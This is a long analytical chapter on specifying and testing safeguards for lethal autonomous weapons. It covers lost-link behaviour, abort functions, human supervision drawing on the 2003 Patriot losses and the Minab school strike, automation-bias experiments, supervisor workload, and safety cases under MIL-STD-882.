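The hardest part of the protocol to write is the rule for what happens when the link to the operator fails. Hall (2017) points out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that a system's degree of autonomy can change as it goes in and out of contact. When the link drops, a supervised weapon becomes unsupervised without anyone having decided that it should.

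Some losses of communication are planned, for example when a vehicle goes underwater. The Department of Defense wants systems to distinguish these from unexpected losses, and to move to a safe state once an unexpected loss has continued for a set time. If that time is too short, the weapon abandons its mission whenever the link drops briefly. If it is 30 seconds, a bus travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can cover 500 metres before the weapon responds. It would be better to withhold fire as soon as the link drops and use the timer only to decide when to leave.

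The machine may not be able to stop safely. The guides describe a ground vehicle that rolls down a slope into people after losing communications, and an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat went into its preset "safe" state and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. A drone has to come down somewhere, and if it is still armed, it endangers whoever finds it.

*Continuing* preserves the mission, and Hall counts the ability to operate without communications among the main advantages of autonomy. But nobody can cancel an attack if the situation changes, for example because a tank crew radios its surrender. The Department of Defense advises that a weapon out of contact should attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has already selected, and that the authorisation should expire. If a group means one column of tanks that the operator has seen, the weapon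 in the running example has to stop attacking when the link fails, but if it means every listed tank in the zone, the weapon can carry on until the authorisation expires. The UN chair's distinction between a particular formation and a class of targets raises the same issue.

*Returning* takes a live weapon over everyone between the zone and the base, then delivers it to a ground crew, who under both guides should treat it as unsafe until they can verify otherwise. In 2007 the Department of Defense gave the worrying example of an aircraft that loses its link just after receiving an order to fire, heads for home as instructed, and regains contact on the way, which raises the question of whether it then carries out the order. Under the guide, the weapons should default to "an expected state", and the 2021 version has almost the same wording, but neither specifies what that state is. A specification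 should say that losing the link cancels every pending order to fire, and that a reconnected weapon stays in the holding state until an operator gives a new order.

For the running example, the least dangerous sequence is probably to hold fire at once, try to reconnect for a set time, and then follow an approved route to a recovery point on empty ground. If the weapon lacks the fuel or navigation to get there, it should come down at the nearest backup site that people chose before launch. The Department of Defense recommends such alternative recovery points, which an operator can also change during the mission.

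If the weapon stops its attack when it loses the link to its supervisor, an enemy can end the attack by jamming the link, without destroying anything. A commander may find that unacceptable. In that case, because a supervisor can't intervene over a jammed link, people should approve the weapon only as one that operates without supervision, with limits tight enough to be safe if nobody ever intervenes.

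None of this applies directly to other weapons. If a ship's defensive gun stops firing whenever its control link fails, the next missile may kill the crew, so it could be safer for the gun to keep firing. "Fail-safe" means reverting to a known safe state, but the 2021 guide defines a safe state in two ways. The main text defines it as a state with an acceptable level of risk for the circumstances, while the glossary defines it as one in which the system can do no harm to people or anything else. An armed drone in flight can't meet the glossary definition. It may meet the main text's definition, but only after someone has decided which risks are acceptable, and to whom.

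### Switching the weapon off

The UN draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) treats timely deactivation and several automatic mechanisms as alternatives, but they present different hazards. Deactivation stops the weapon from operating, though its explosive may still be live. Self-neutralisation prevents the explosive from going off as designed. Self-destruction removes most of the weapon but causes an explosion, possibly next to someone.

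The operator's stop command should not depend on the software it is meant to stop. The Department of Defense recommends an abort function separate from the AI, perhaps with its own communications path, but only where this is "appropriate and feasible". It also suggests requiring two separate actions to trigger the abort switch, to prevent accidental use, while keeping it quick enough to prevent harm. Testers can time trained operators to see whether a design achieves both.

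Self-destruction is especially hard to specify for a lost link, because the same guide calls for the system to alert the operator beforehand and allow an override, and neither is possible without contact. A specification could restrict self-destruction to places that people have designated and cleared. For a drone carrying explosives over a town, neutralisation is likely to be safer, although falling debris can still injure people.

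Some drones are not meant to come back. The 2007 guide covered only systems designed to return or be recoverable, and required safe recovery. In 2021 the requirement became safe recovery "if recovery is intended". The specification for a one-way weapon has to define where and how the weapon ends its flight if it finds no target.

Test ranges sometimes require stronger safeguards than a weapon has in service. In another of the 2007 examples, a range required an independent engine cut-off and parachute on an unmanned aircraft for its early tests, and engineers removed them once the tests had verified the aircraft's safe limits. Removing them may be justified for an aircraft that only has to stay on course. But if testers had to use such a cut-off to prevent a wrongful attack, they should count the trial as a failure, since the fielded weapon might have no equivalent.

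### Stopping a whole group

A stop order to a group of weapons is less reliable than one to a single weapon. Suppose each of 20 weapons has a 99% chance of receiving and obeying the order, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stop is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%, so at least one weapon carries on nearly one time in five.

The Department of Defense wants each unit to have its own abort, in case it fails to act on an order to the group. It also recommends keeping account of every unit until the mission ends, so a display showing that "the group" has stopped isn't enough. The abort also has to reach the right unit. In one test described in the 2007 guide, the controller of one ground vehicle was able to log in to another and control it. With twenty similar drones, an operator could easily stop the wrong one.

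Expiring permission is more robust than a stop order. Each weapon may attack only while it keeps receiving fresh authorisations, so a lost message leads to a missed target, whereas a lost stop order could lead to an unwanted strike. Jamming would still disable the group, as it would a single supervised weapon.

Units that lose contact with one another can't keep a shared count of their attacks. If a group of 20 weapons is allowed 20 engagements in total, the simplest solution is to give each weapon one before launch. Some will come back with theirs unused while others run out, but the group can't exceed its total as long as each weapon's counter works.

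### Records of each decision

When something goes wrong, investigators need to know which safeguard failed. If the weapon destroys a lorry outside the zone, the classifier misclassified the vehicle, and the monitor must have either had the wrong position or failed to act on the right one. If an operator tried to cancel the strike, the stop order may have arrived too late.

The Department of Defense recommends time stamps on the sensor data used to select targets, and suggests that systems retain their last known state and configuration for use after a failure. The specification for an armed system should go further and require each record to contain the image, the score, the software version, the weapon's state, the result of every check, the condition of the link and the authorisation in force. The weapon should store this record before it fires, and should not fire if it can't store it.

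The weapon should also record the attacks its safeguards prevented. If the classifier labelled a bus as a tank and only the distance check prevented a strike, engineers need to find out before the weapon encounters another bus that is far enough from everything else to pass that check.

Self-destruction can destroy the record of the weapon's decisions along with the weapon. The weapon can send copies to the operator during the mission, but only while the link works, so the record of decisions made after the link fails, when nobody is monitoring the weapon, can still be lost. Neutralising the weapon instead preserves the record, but the enemy may recover it, along with the classifier.

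## Human oversight as a requirement that can be tested

Several of the safeguards in the engagement protocol depend on a human operator. If a specification requires only "an operator", without stating what this person must see, know and be able to do, an army could satisfy it with one tired soldier watching twenty screens.

### Three roles and three phrases

A human can approve each strike before it happens, veto strikes that the weapon would otherwise carry out, or set the mission (the targets, the area and the period) and leave the rest to the weapon. A weapon that needs an operator's approval for every strike is not a LAWS, but changing a setting often makes it one.

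In the running example, suppose a bus half-hidden by smoke stops behind a tank, and the civilian detector misses it. An operator who has to approve the strike can save the passengers by noticing the bus and withholding approval. An operator with a veto must also act before the weapon fires. If a commander has only set the mission, nobody is looking and the weapon fires. If the link fails, only the weapon that needs approval is certain to stop attacking.

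The phrases diplomats argue about don't correspond to these roles. Some supporters of "meaningful human control", which the campaign group Article 36 promoted, insist that a human must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens. Others think careful planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures is enough. The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" could permit any of the three roles, as long as officials consider the level appropriate. The UN draft's "context-appropriate human judgement and control" also requires control, but how much depends on the context. A commander who judged well and then lost all influence over the weapon might not meet it. On a permissive reading, setting the mission satisfies all three phrases when the weapon is used in an empty desert, and a determined official could argue the same for a busy road, so a tester with only the phrase to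 go on could never fail a weapon.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to turn "meaningful human control" into design requirements. They point out that a person can be present and still control very little, for example if the job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They propose two conditions that a system must meet together.

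The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who defined knowledge partly by what a person would believe if the facts were different. A system that meets the condition would register children at the target if, and only if, they were there, and it would stop if their presence gave the commander a reason to stop.

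Testers could check this with pairs of scenes. In some pairs, the scenes differ in a fact that matters, such as whether a bus is beside the tank, and the weapon's behaviour should change. In others, they differ only in something irrelevant, such as the ground under the tank, and the behaviour should stay the same. The weapon in the running example passes the bus test if its civilian detector works. It fails if the tank's crew surrenders by radio, because it has no way to receive the message. If an operator hears the surrender and can cancel the attack in time, the weapon and operator together pass.

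A specification would need to fill gaps in the condition. The reasons can come from designers or legislators as well as the operator, and people may disagree about which ones are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system can pursue a bad goal while under meaningful human control, so meeting the condition doesn't make an attack lawful.

The tracing condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and use. A drunk driver, for example, may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. A commander who activates the weapon on a road full of lorries, knowing that it confuses loaded lorries with tanks, is in much the same position. If nobody told the commander about this error, the responsibility may lie with whoever found it in testing and did not report it.

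An auditor could test human oversight by picking an engagement from a trial at random, asking who is responsible for it, and checking whether that person could have predicted it. Good records help, but a log of which software version was in use doesn't show that anyone understood how it would behave.

By these two conditions, the person closest to the firing decision doesn't always have the most control. An operator who approves a strike every five seconds may meet neither, while a commander who knows the weapon's faults and sends it into an empty desert for twenty minutes could come close to meeting both.

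### The Patriot losses of 2003

The best-documented failure of supervision involves Patriot, an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. It has human operators and uses programmed rules to recognise targets. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's equipment sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply, most likely because the aircraft's transponder had lost power without any warning to the airmen. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in line with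 their rules of engagement.

According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. But the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice at recognising false alarms. This crew also lacked information that might have made them doubt the computer's classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and their battery did not have a set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used.

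The crew launched the missile themselves, so on paper this was the strictest of the three human roles.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and designed for heavy missile attacks. But during the war, Patriot faced only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every missile. The board called for more operator involvement and control, although Patriot had engaged all nine missiles under the existing protocol and none of them did any damage.

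The figures resemble those for the open road in the running example. Two wrongful engagements in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, which sounds like an excellent record. But American units made only 11 engagements in all, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft, as Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, points out. (With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.)

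Hawley studied the losses for the Army Research Laboratory and was reluctant to put much blame on the crews, who had done what the Army taught them. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified some aircraft, but this information never reached the operators' training, which consisted largely of rote drills. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. On the tracing condition, responsibility for the deaths therefore goes back years before the launch, to designers, trainers and commanders. Hawley counts supervision as effective only if soldiers make the final decision themselves rather than uncritically accept the machine's recommendation, and a record of button presses can't show which of these they did.

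### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

Supervisors can rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias) or reject its advice when they should trust it (algorithm aversion).

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports an experiment in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries did a task similar to the Patriot crew's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or the enemy's. They then usually received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

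After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people in the middle of the range and 16% for those with the most. People with a little knowledge of AI therefore deferred to it most, which is a reason to be wary of very short training courses. But changing an answer isn't always a mistake, and many participants had no good reason to stick to their first one. In practice rounds, they were right only 53% of the time, when guessing would score 50%.

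For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same test in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, which matter more here, the predicted rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjustment for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences.

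Both groups' apparent rate of rejecting correct advice, about 45% of trials, would make distrust the bigger problem but is probably misleading. The analysis seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. It has 516 trials, and about 520 would be expected from 236 cadets who each completed five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44% of them. Distrust can still be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected this and shot the plane down.

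The cadets' results are encouraging, but they don't show that military training caused the difference. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, the two surveys were three years apart, and nobody was exhausted or in danger. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas the supervisor of a weapon normally sees the machine's label first. The experiment couldn't measure omissions, in which people fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm. Omissions may be the main danger for a supervisor with a veto, who may not intervene if the civilian detector fails to detect the bus.

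People can become worse at supervising a machine as it becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Improving the classifier is still worthwhile. If its errors fall tenfold and supervisors miss twice as large a share of them, a fifth as many get through. But because supervisors' error rates can change with the machine, engineers have to test the classifier and supervisor together. They can't multiply the classifier's error rate by a supervisor's error rate measured on another machine.

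### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. This was AI-assisted targeting rather than an attack by an autonomous weapon, because the military had selected a fixed site in advance. The strike shows that human review can fail even when reviewers have more than a minute to decide.

The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children, though the counts vary. President Trump blamed Iran. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile, a weapon the United States uses, striking next to the school. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, possibly because of outdated targeting data. The military had not officially accepted responsibility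 when The Yeshiva World published *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. According to Egypt Independent (2026), lawmakers say that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command, which ran the campaign, held on to it. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the Pentagon still hadn't published its findings by 26 November.

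The role of AI in the school strike is disputed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how US forces relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. But former officials and others interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said the error was human. They said the school lay inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that was probably on a target list compiled over decades, and that analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, along with public information about the school.

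*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a September Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators had listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, together with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). These accounts could all be partly right, but outsiders can't tell without the investigators' report. For example, analysts may have left an old entry in a database, and reviewers may have assumed that anything the software presented to them had been properly checked.

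*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, so they had far more time than the Patriot crew. If the allegation is true, the warnings failed because people could skip them. A specification could require that expired information block an attack until a named person has checked it again.

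Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This may well help, since software can compare satellite images faster than analysts can. But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, although those systems were much older.

### How many weapons one person can supervise

If one supervisor oversees 20 weapons, and each needs a decision every ten minutes, the supervisor faces 120 decisions an hour, or one every 30 seconds. A proper check involves studying the image, looking at the surroundings and consulting a map. If that takes a minute, the supervisor can properly check only half of the decisions.

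In general, with *N* weapons that each raise a decision every *T* minutes, and a check that takes *c* minutes,

$$\text{workload} = \frac{Nc}{T}$$

The ratio of work to available time here is 2, or two minutes of work for every minute available. Better training can fix this only if it makes a proper check faster.

The supervisor's role determines what happens to the 60 decisions that go unchecked each hour. If the weapons need approval, they hold fire and some tanks escape, but if the supervisor only has a veto, the weapons attack. On the open road, where about half of the classifier's proposed targets were wrong, that would mean roughly 30 wrongful strikes an hour, even if the supervisor caught every mistake in the other 60 decisions. This assumes the weapons' limits on engagements allowed so many strikes. In the closed zone, where about 0.1% of proposals were wrong, there would be one wrongful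 strike every 16 hours or so.

With ten weapons the workload is 1, which is still too high because requests don't arrive at even intervals. With five, the supervisor is busy half the time, and if requests arrive at random, another one comes in during 39% of the checks. Real requests would be more bunched than that, since a single convoy could trigger several weapons at once. The specification should therefore limit the workload in the busiest few minutes rather than the average workload.

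### Requirements a tester can check

The evidence suggests requirements like those in the table, with illustrative figures.

| Subject | Sample requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The display shows the target, its surroundings, the age of all information and the objects the classifier is known to confuse | Put a bus near the edge of the scene and count how many supervisors find it |
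| Time | Supervisors have at least 60 seconds between the request and the last moment to cancel | Time it in trials, including delays on the link |
| Authority | Supervisors may stop any attack without asking a superior | Read the standing orders, then have a commander press for an attack during an exercise |
| Workload | Supervisors are busy no more than half the time in the busiest ten minutes, and a request without an answer lapses | Record a full-scale exercise with every weapon active |
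| Training | Supervisors catch at least 95% of planted errors and let through at least 90% of correct proposals | Plant errors without warning, including near the end of a long shift |

The training requirement needs to cover both the share of planted errors a supervisor catches and the share of correct recommendations they veto, because a supervisor who vetoed everything would catch every error. By the rule of three, a supervisor must catch about 60 planted errors without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that they catch at least 95%. Supervisors differ, so one supervisor's result is weak evidence about another's. Planted errors should be used only in exercises, because a false target in a live system could lead to a real strike.

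Some of the planted errors should be things the machine hasn't flagged, to measure omissions. Supervisors could also classify a share of the images before they see the machine's answer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that designs that make people verify the output independently reduce automation bias the most. But independent checks take longer, so each supervisor can oversee fewer weapons.

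Authority is the hardest of these to test, because an exercise can't reproduce the career consequences of stopping a lawful attack by mistake. An auditor can check how often supervisors have used the veto. If nobody has used it in 1,000 decisions, the proposals may all have been good, or supervisors may be afraid to object. Planting errors in some proposals can help show which.

Someone also needs the authority to stop a whole campaign. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that no American rule requires a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. A specification could similarly require every weapon with the same software version to hold fire after a suspected wrongful strike until people outside the chain of command have reviewed what happened.

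### When there is no time to supervise

Critics object that human supervision is nominal when a weapon acts at machine speed. A sailor supervising a ship's defensive gun can do little in the few seconds available except let it fire. If offensive weapons become as fast and operate in large numbers, their supervisors will be in the same position. An army could still point to a human with a veto and blame that person afterwards, although nobody could have used the veto in time.

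The usual reply is that people can exercise control when they set the mission. The Tornado case partly supports this. The British inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. Planners had also set the return route without considering the Patriot batteries. Tighter criteria or a different route could have saved the airmen without anyone having to think faster. But the Defense Science Board wanted more operator control during the fighting, because the designers had prepared the protocol for a different kind of battle.

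Human control exercised before launch is enough only where little can change afterward, as in a sealed stretch of desert. On an open road, where conditions can change, neither control before launch nor supervision after it is adequate if the supervisor has no time to check.

A specification should count supervisors as a safeguard only if tests show that they catch errors at the planned workload. If they don't, the weapon needs the same tight limits as one that operates without supervision. The supervisors can stay, since they may occasionally catch an error, but their presence shouldn't be a reason to accept a less accurate classifier.

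## The safety case and the question of acceptable risk

A safety case is the written argument for deciding that a weapon's operating limits, test results and supervisors' scores together make it safe enough to use. It covers one system in one stated use, so a case for using a weapon against tanks in an empty desert would not support using the same weapon on a busy road.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

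Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their safety case templates at Adelard, a British safety consultancy working for Dstl. In these templates, a claim is a statement about the system, such as "the weapon cannot fire outside its zone". Evidence is a fact such as a trial result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. "Acceptably safe" is too vague for evidence to support or refute directly, so engineers break it into smaller claims until each one is specific enough.

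At the top level, engineers have to show that the requirements cover everything that matters for safety, that the system meets them when it enters service, and that it will keep meeting them. Each step in the argument also needs a "side claim" to justify it. If engineers replace "the weapon will not attack ambulances" with "the weapon attacked none of 300 ambulances in trials", the side claim is that the trials resembled real encounters, which may be much harder to support than the trial result. Engineers also need reasons to trust the evidence, then reasons to trust those reasons, which the Adelard team admits "could get horribly recursive".

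A defeater is a stated reason why the argument might fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a trial in which the weapon attacked an ambulance. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the developers having already trained the classifier on the same 300 ambulances. Engineers can respond with new evidence, narrow the claim, or record the doubt and leave it for whoever approves the weapon. Adelard collected defeaters at workshops with British defence staff and outside experts from the United States and Germany. It also suggests writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim, which is a good idea because the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved.

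Adelard designed the templates for a supply vehicle and a surveillance drone with only passive defences, such as armour, not for weapons. It could therefore assume "limited tension between operational needs and safety", and it set aside the ethics and legality of autonomous weapons. When the situation is unclear, a supply vehicle can usually stop with little harm, but if a weapon holds fire, the tank it did not attack may kill someone on the weapon's own side.

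### A short case for the weapon in the marked zone

For the running example, the top claim might be that one software version is acceptably safe for attacking listed tanks, in one closed desert zone, for two hours. A much-shortened case could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover every serious hazard | Hazard analysis; legal review | Nobody considered wounded soldiers sheltering behind a tank |
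| The weapon cannot fire outside its zone or period | Proof about the firing code; range trials | The position reading is wrong |
| The classifier wrongly flags at most one in 10,000 other vehicles | 30,000 clean trials | Most trials used the same few lorries |
| Vehicles in the zone resemble those in the trials | Surveillance of the roads; a list of local vehicles | An unlisted type of ambulance drives in |
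| The weapon holds fire when people are near | Trials of the civilian detector | Smoke hides them |
| The other claims stay true in service | Frozen software; incident reports | Nobody inspects what the weapon hit |

The weakest part of the safety case is the claim that vehicles in the zone resemble those in the trials. Testers can't verify this in advance, and a run-time monitor won't detect the error if the classifier labels an unfamiliar ambulance as a tank with high confidence.

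A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose ten vehicles other than tanks enter the zone, and the weapon attacks whatever the classifier flags. If the vehicles resemble those in the trials, the expected number of wrongful engagements is at most 0.001 per mission. If they don't, suppose the classifier flags 10% of them, so the expected number is 1. With a 5% chance that they don't, the overall expectation is

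$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 0.051$$

The figures are illustrative, but the 5% doubt makes the expected harm about 50 times higher than the trials suggest. Thousands more clean trials with the same kinds of vehicle would barely reduce the expected harm, so the money would be better spent on finding out which kinds of vehicle drive through the zone.

In practice, nobody knows whether the doubt in a safety case is 5% or 20%. Bloomfield and colleagues treat calculating confidence as a research topic, and expect that in many cases engineers will assess defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) in words. That is reasonable, provided that engineers explain why they judge a doubt insignificant.

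### How the US military grades risk

American programmes grade hazards using a military standard, MIL-STD-882. The main text of the current edition, 882E, is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the version amended by Change 1 in September 2023 as the most current.

Engineers give each hazard a severity and a probability. One death is enough to make a hazard "Catastrophic", the top of four severity levels. Probability runs from "Frequent" to "Improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, with a separate level for hazards that engineers have eliminated. A matrix combines the two into a risk level. A Catastrophic hazard is a High risk if it is likely to occur at some time in the life of an item, Serious if it is unlikely but possible, and Medium rather than Low even if it is Improbable.

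This scheme is useful for comparing hazards but crude for weapons. An attack on a bus with forty passengers gets the same severity rating as one that kills a single driver. Destroying a farmer's empty lorry could be rated "Negligible", because it hurts nobody and costs less than $100,000.

The standard also ranks safeguards in order of preference: eliminating the hazard, changing the design, adding protective devices, adding warnings, and relying on procedures and training. For hazards that could kill, it advises against relying on procedures and training alone. Yet closing the road, which did more than any other measure in the earlier calculation, is a procedure. A commander who relies on it should have a second safeguard that works if someone opens the road.

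Software gets a different treatment because its failure probability is hard to estimate and past data are little help. The Department of Defense grades it by severity and by how much control it has:

| Software control category | In the running example | Work required if someone could die |
|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Nothing can detect and stop a wrongful attack in time | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
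| 2, semi-autonomous | An independent safeguard has time to intervene | The same |
| 3, redundant | Something else must complete the command, with independent safeguards against each hazard | The same, without the code analysis |
| 4, influential | The software only informs an operator, who need not act to prevent an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |

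(Category 5 is software with no effect on safety.)

The classifier in the running example belongs in category 1 or 2, both of which require code analysis. US Navy safety engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) conclude in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* that the required work would likely be impossible to complete for such a learned function. If the work hasn't been done for ordinary software, a programme manager can pay for it or ask for formal acceptance of a High risk. Paying for it may not be possible with a classifier, and the risk then stays High however well the weapon performs in trials.

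Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend redesigning systems so that learned functions have less control, ideally moving them to category 3. For the tank classifier, this would mean either adding an independent way to recognise tanks or having a person complete each command to fire, in which case the weapon would no longer be a LAWS. Category 3 requires protection against each hazard, including misidentified lorries, but programme managers will be tempted to count the run-time monitor as the independent safeguard even if it does not cover them all.

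The Pentagon has known about this problem for years. The cover letter of a January 2021 draft of the next edition, 882F, called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking" (quoted in Green, 2023, *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*). The draft's criticality ratings for AI were unfinished. Two Pentagon officials, DeLuca and Vega, reported in *MIL-STD-882E* (October 2024) that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. They expected the Air Force to prepare 882F only if the Pentagon approved a revision.

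### Intended killing and accidents

MIL-STD-882E defines a "mishap" as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. The term covers killing an ambulance crew by mistake but not killing a tank crew on purpose. This distinction is sensible because a lethal weapon could never pass a safety test that counted every death as a failure.

A civilian death that the commander expected and accepted is difficult to classify. Suppose a commander attacks a tank knowing that a farmer in a nearby house may die, and the farmer dies. Whether the death was "unintentional" is debatable, so an engineer could leave it out of the safety figures without breaking any rule. The standard explicitly counts environmental damage from planned events as a mishap but has no such wording for planned harm to people.

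Change 1 partly fills the gap. Its new definition of civilian harm, reproduced in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), covers civilian deaths and injuries from military operations, whether or not anyone intended them. The change added protection against such harm to the requirements that programmes may have to identify. The Pentagon ordered the change so that safety reviews would cover features such as aborting a weapon after launch. But Hales's list of changes doesn't include a new definition of "mishap" or new risk tables.

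A specification should keep separate counts of attacks on the wrong target, civilian deaths that the commander accepted in advance, and civilian deaths beyond those. Adding them together would hide whether the classifier or the commander needs correcting.

### What counts as acceptable

882E defines acceptable risk as the risk that the responsible authority is willing to accept without further safeguards, but the definition gives that authority no criteria for deciding. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes that the standard aims in practice for acceptable risk, even though it defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause harm.

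British practice is a little more demanding. A risk must be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", so engineers have to adopt any further safeguard that is practicable. Whether a safeguard is practicable depends mostly on money for a supply vehicle, but for a weapon someone has to judge how much military value to give up, because holding fire more often always reduces the risk to civilians. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that society may tolerate less risk from an autonomous system than from a traditional one.

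*A fixed failure rate* is the easiest standard to test against. If the limit is one wrongful engagement per 10,000 encounters, the testers know what they have to show. But people can make a rate look better by choosing what to divide by. One wrongful attack per 10,000 flights may sound low to the buyer of a single drone, but an army that launches 10,000 of them should expect about one such attack. A fixed rate also doesn't account for the alternatives, so it could rule out a weapon that would have replaced something much worse.

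Arkin compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers, and his best-known claim is that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. He argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is more certain, and that it won't kill out of fear, anger or revenge. Arkin has cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants.

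The argument is serious because a weapon that prevented massacres would be worth having even if imperfect. But the survey covered acts such as kicking people or needlessly damaging property, so it doesn't measure how often soldiers attack the wrong vehicle. Nobody knows that rate well, because investigators often can't reach the site, armies keep their records secret, and the two sides disagree about who was a civilian.

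The amount of testing a machine needs depends on the error rate it has to beat, and Patriot's plausible error rate ranges from 2% to 52%. A machine could show that it beats 52% with five engagements without an error, but it would need about 150 to show that it beats 2%. Patriot crews were also relying on a machine, so their error rate doesn't measure human performance alone.

The human record also mixes murder with honest mistakes, and only the murders are evidence for Arkin's point about anger. Because a machine never takes revenge, it could commit fewer murders and mistakes in total than soldiers do, even if it misidentified more lorries. It would also carry out a commander's order to attack a village, which some soldiers would refuse. A lower error rate can still mean more deaths if the army attacks more often. Soldiers who err in 1% of 100 attacks make one mistake, while machines that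 err in 0.5% of 1,000 attacks make five.

*The best available alternative weapon* is a better comparison because commanders have a legal duty to choose means that spare civilians. That duty may oblige a commander to use a remotely piloted drone instead of the autonomous weapon. But if jamming has grounded the drone and the only other option is shelling a road lined with houses, the autonomous weapon may be a much better choice.

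How well a weapon does by this standard depends on which alternative somebody chooses for the comparison. Almost any weapon looks good next to unguided artillery, and an army that stops buying piloted drones removes the alternative most likely to make its new weapon look bad. The alternatives should include waiting and not attacking at all. Because the alternatives change from mission to mission, officials can't make a single comparison that covers every use when they approve the weapon.

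A fixed rate works best as an upper limit that no military advantage can override, with the commander comparing alternatives within that limit. Human performance is worth measuring, but the current data are too poor to justify approving a weapon on the ground that it outperforms people.

### Who judges the case

Lawyers decide whether a state could use the weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't prescribe a procedure, require states to publish the result, or give any outside body the power to check it. The United States is not a party but carries out legal reviews under its own policy.

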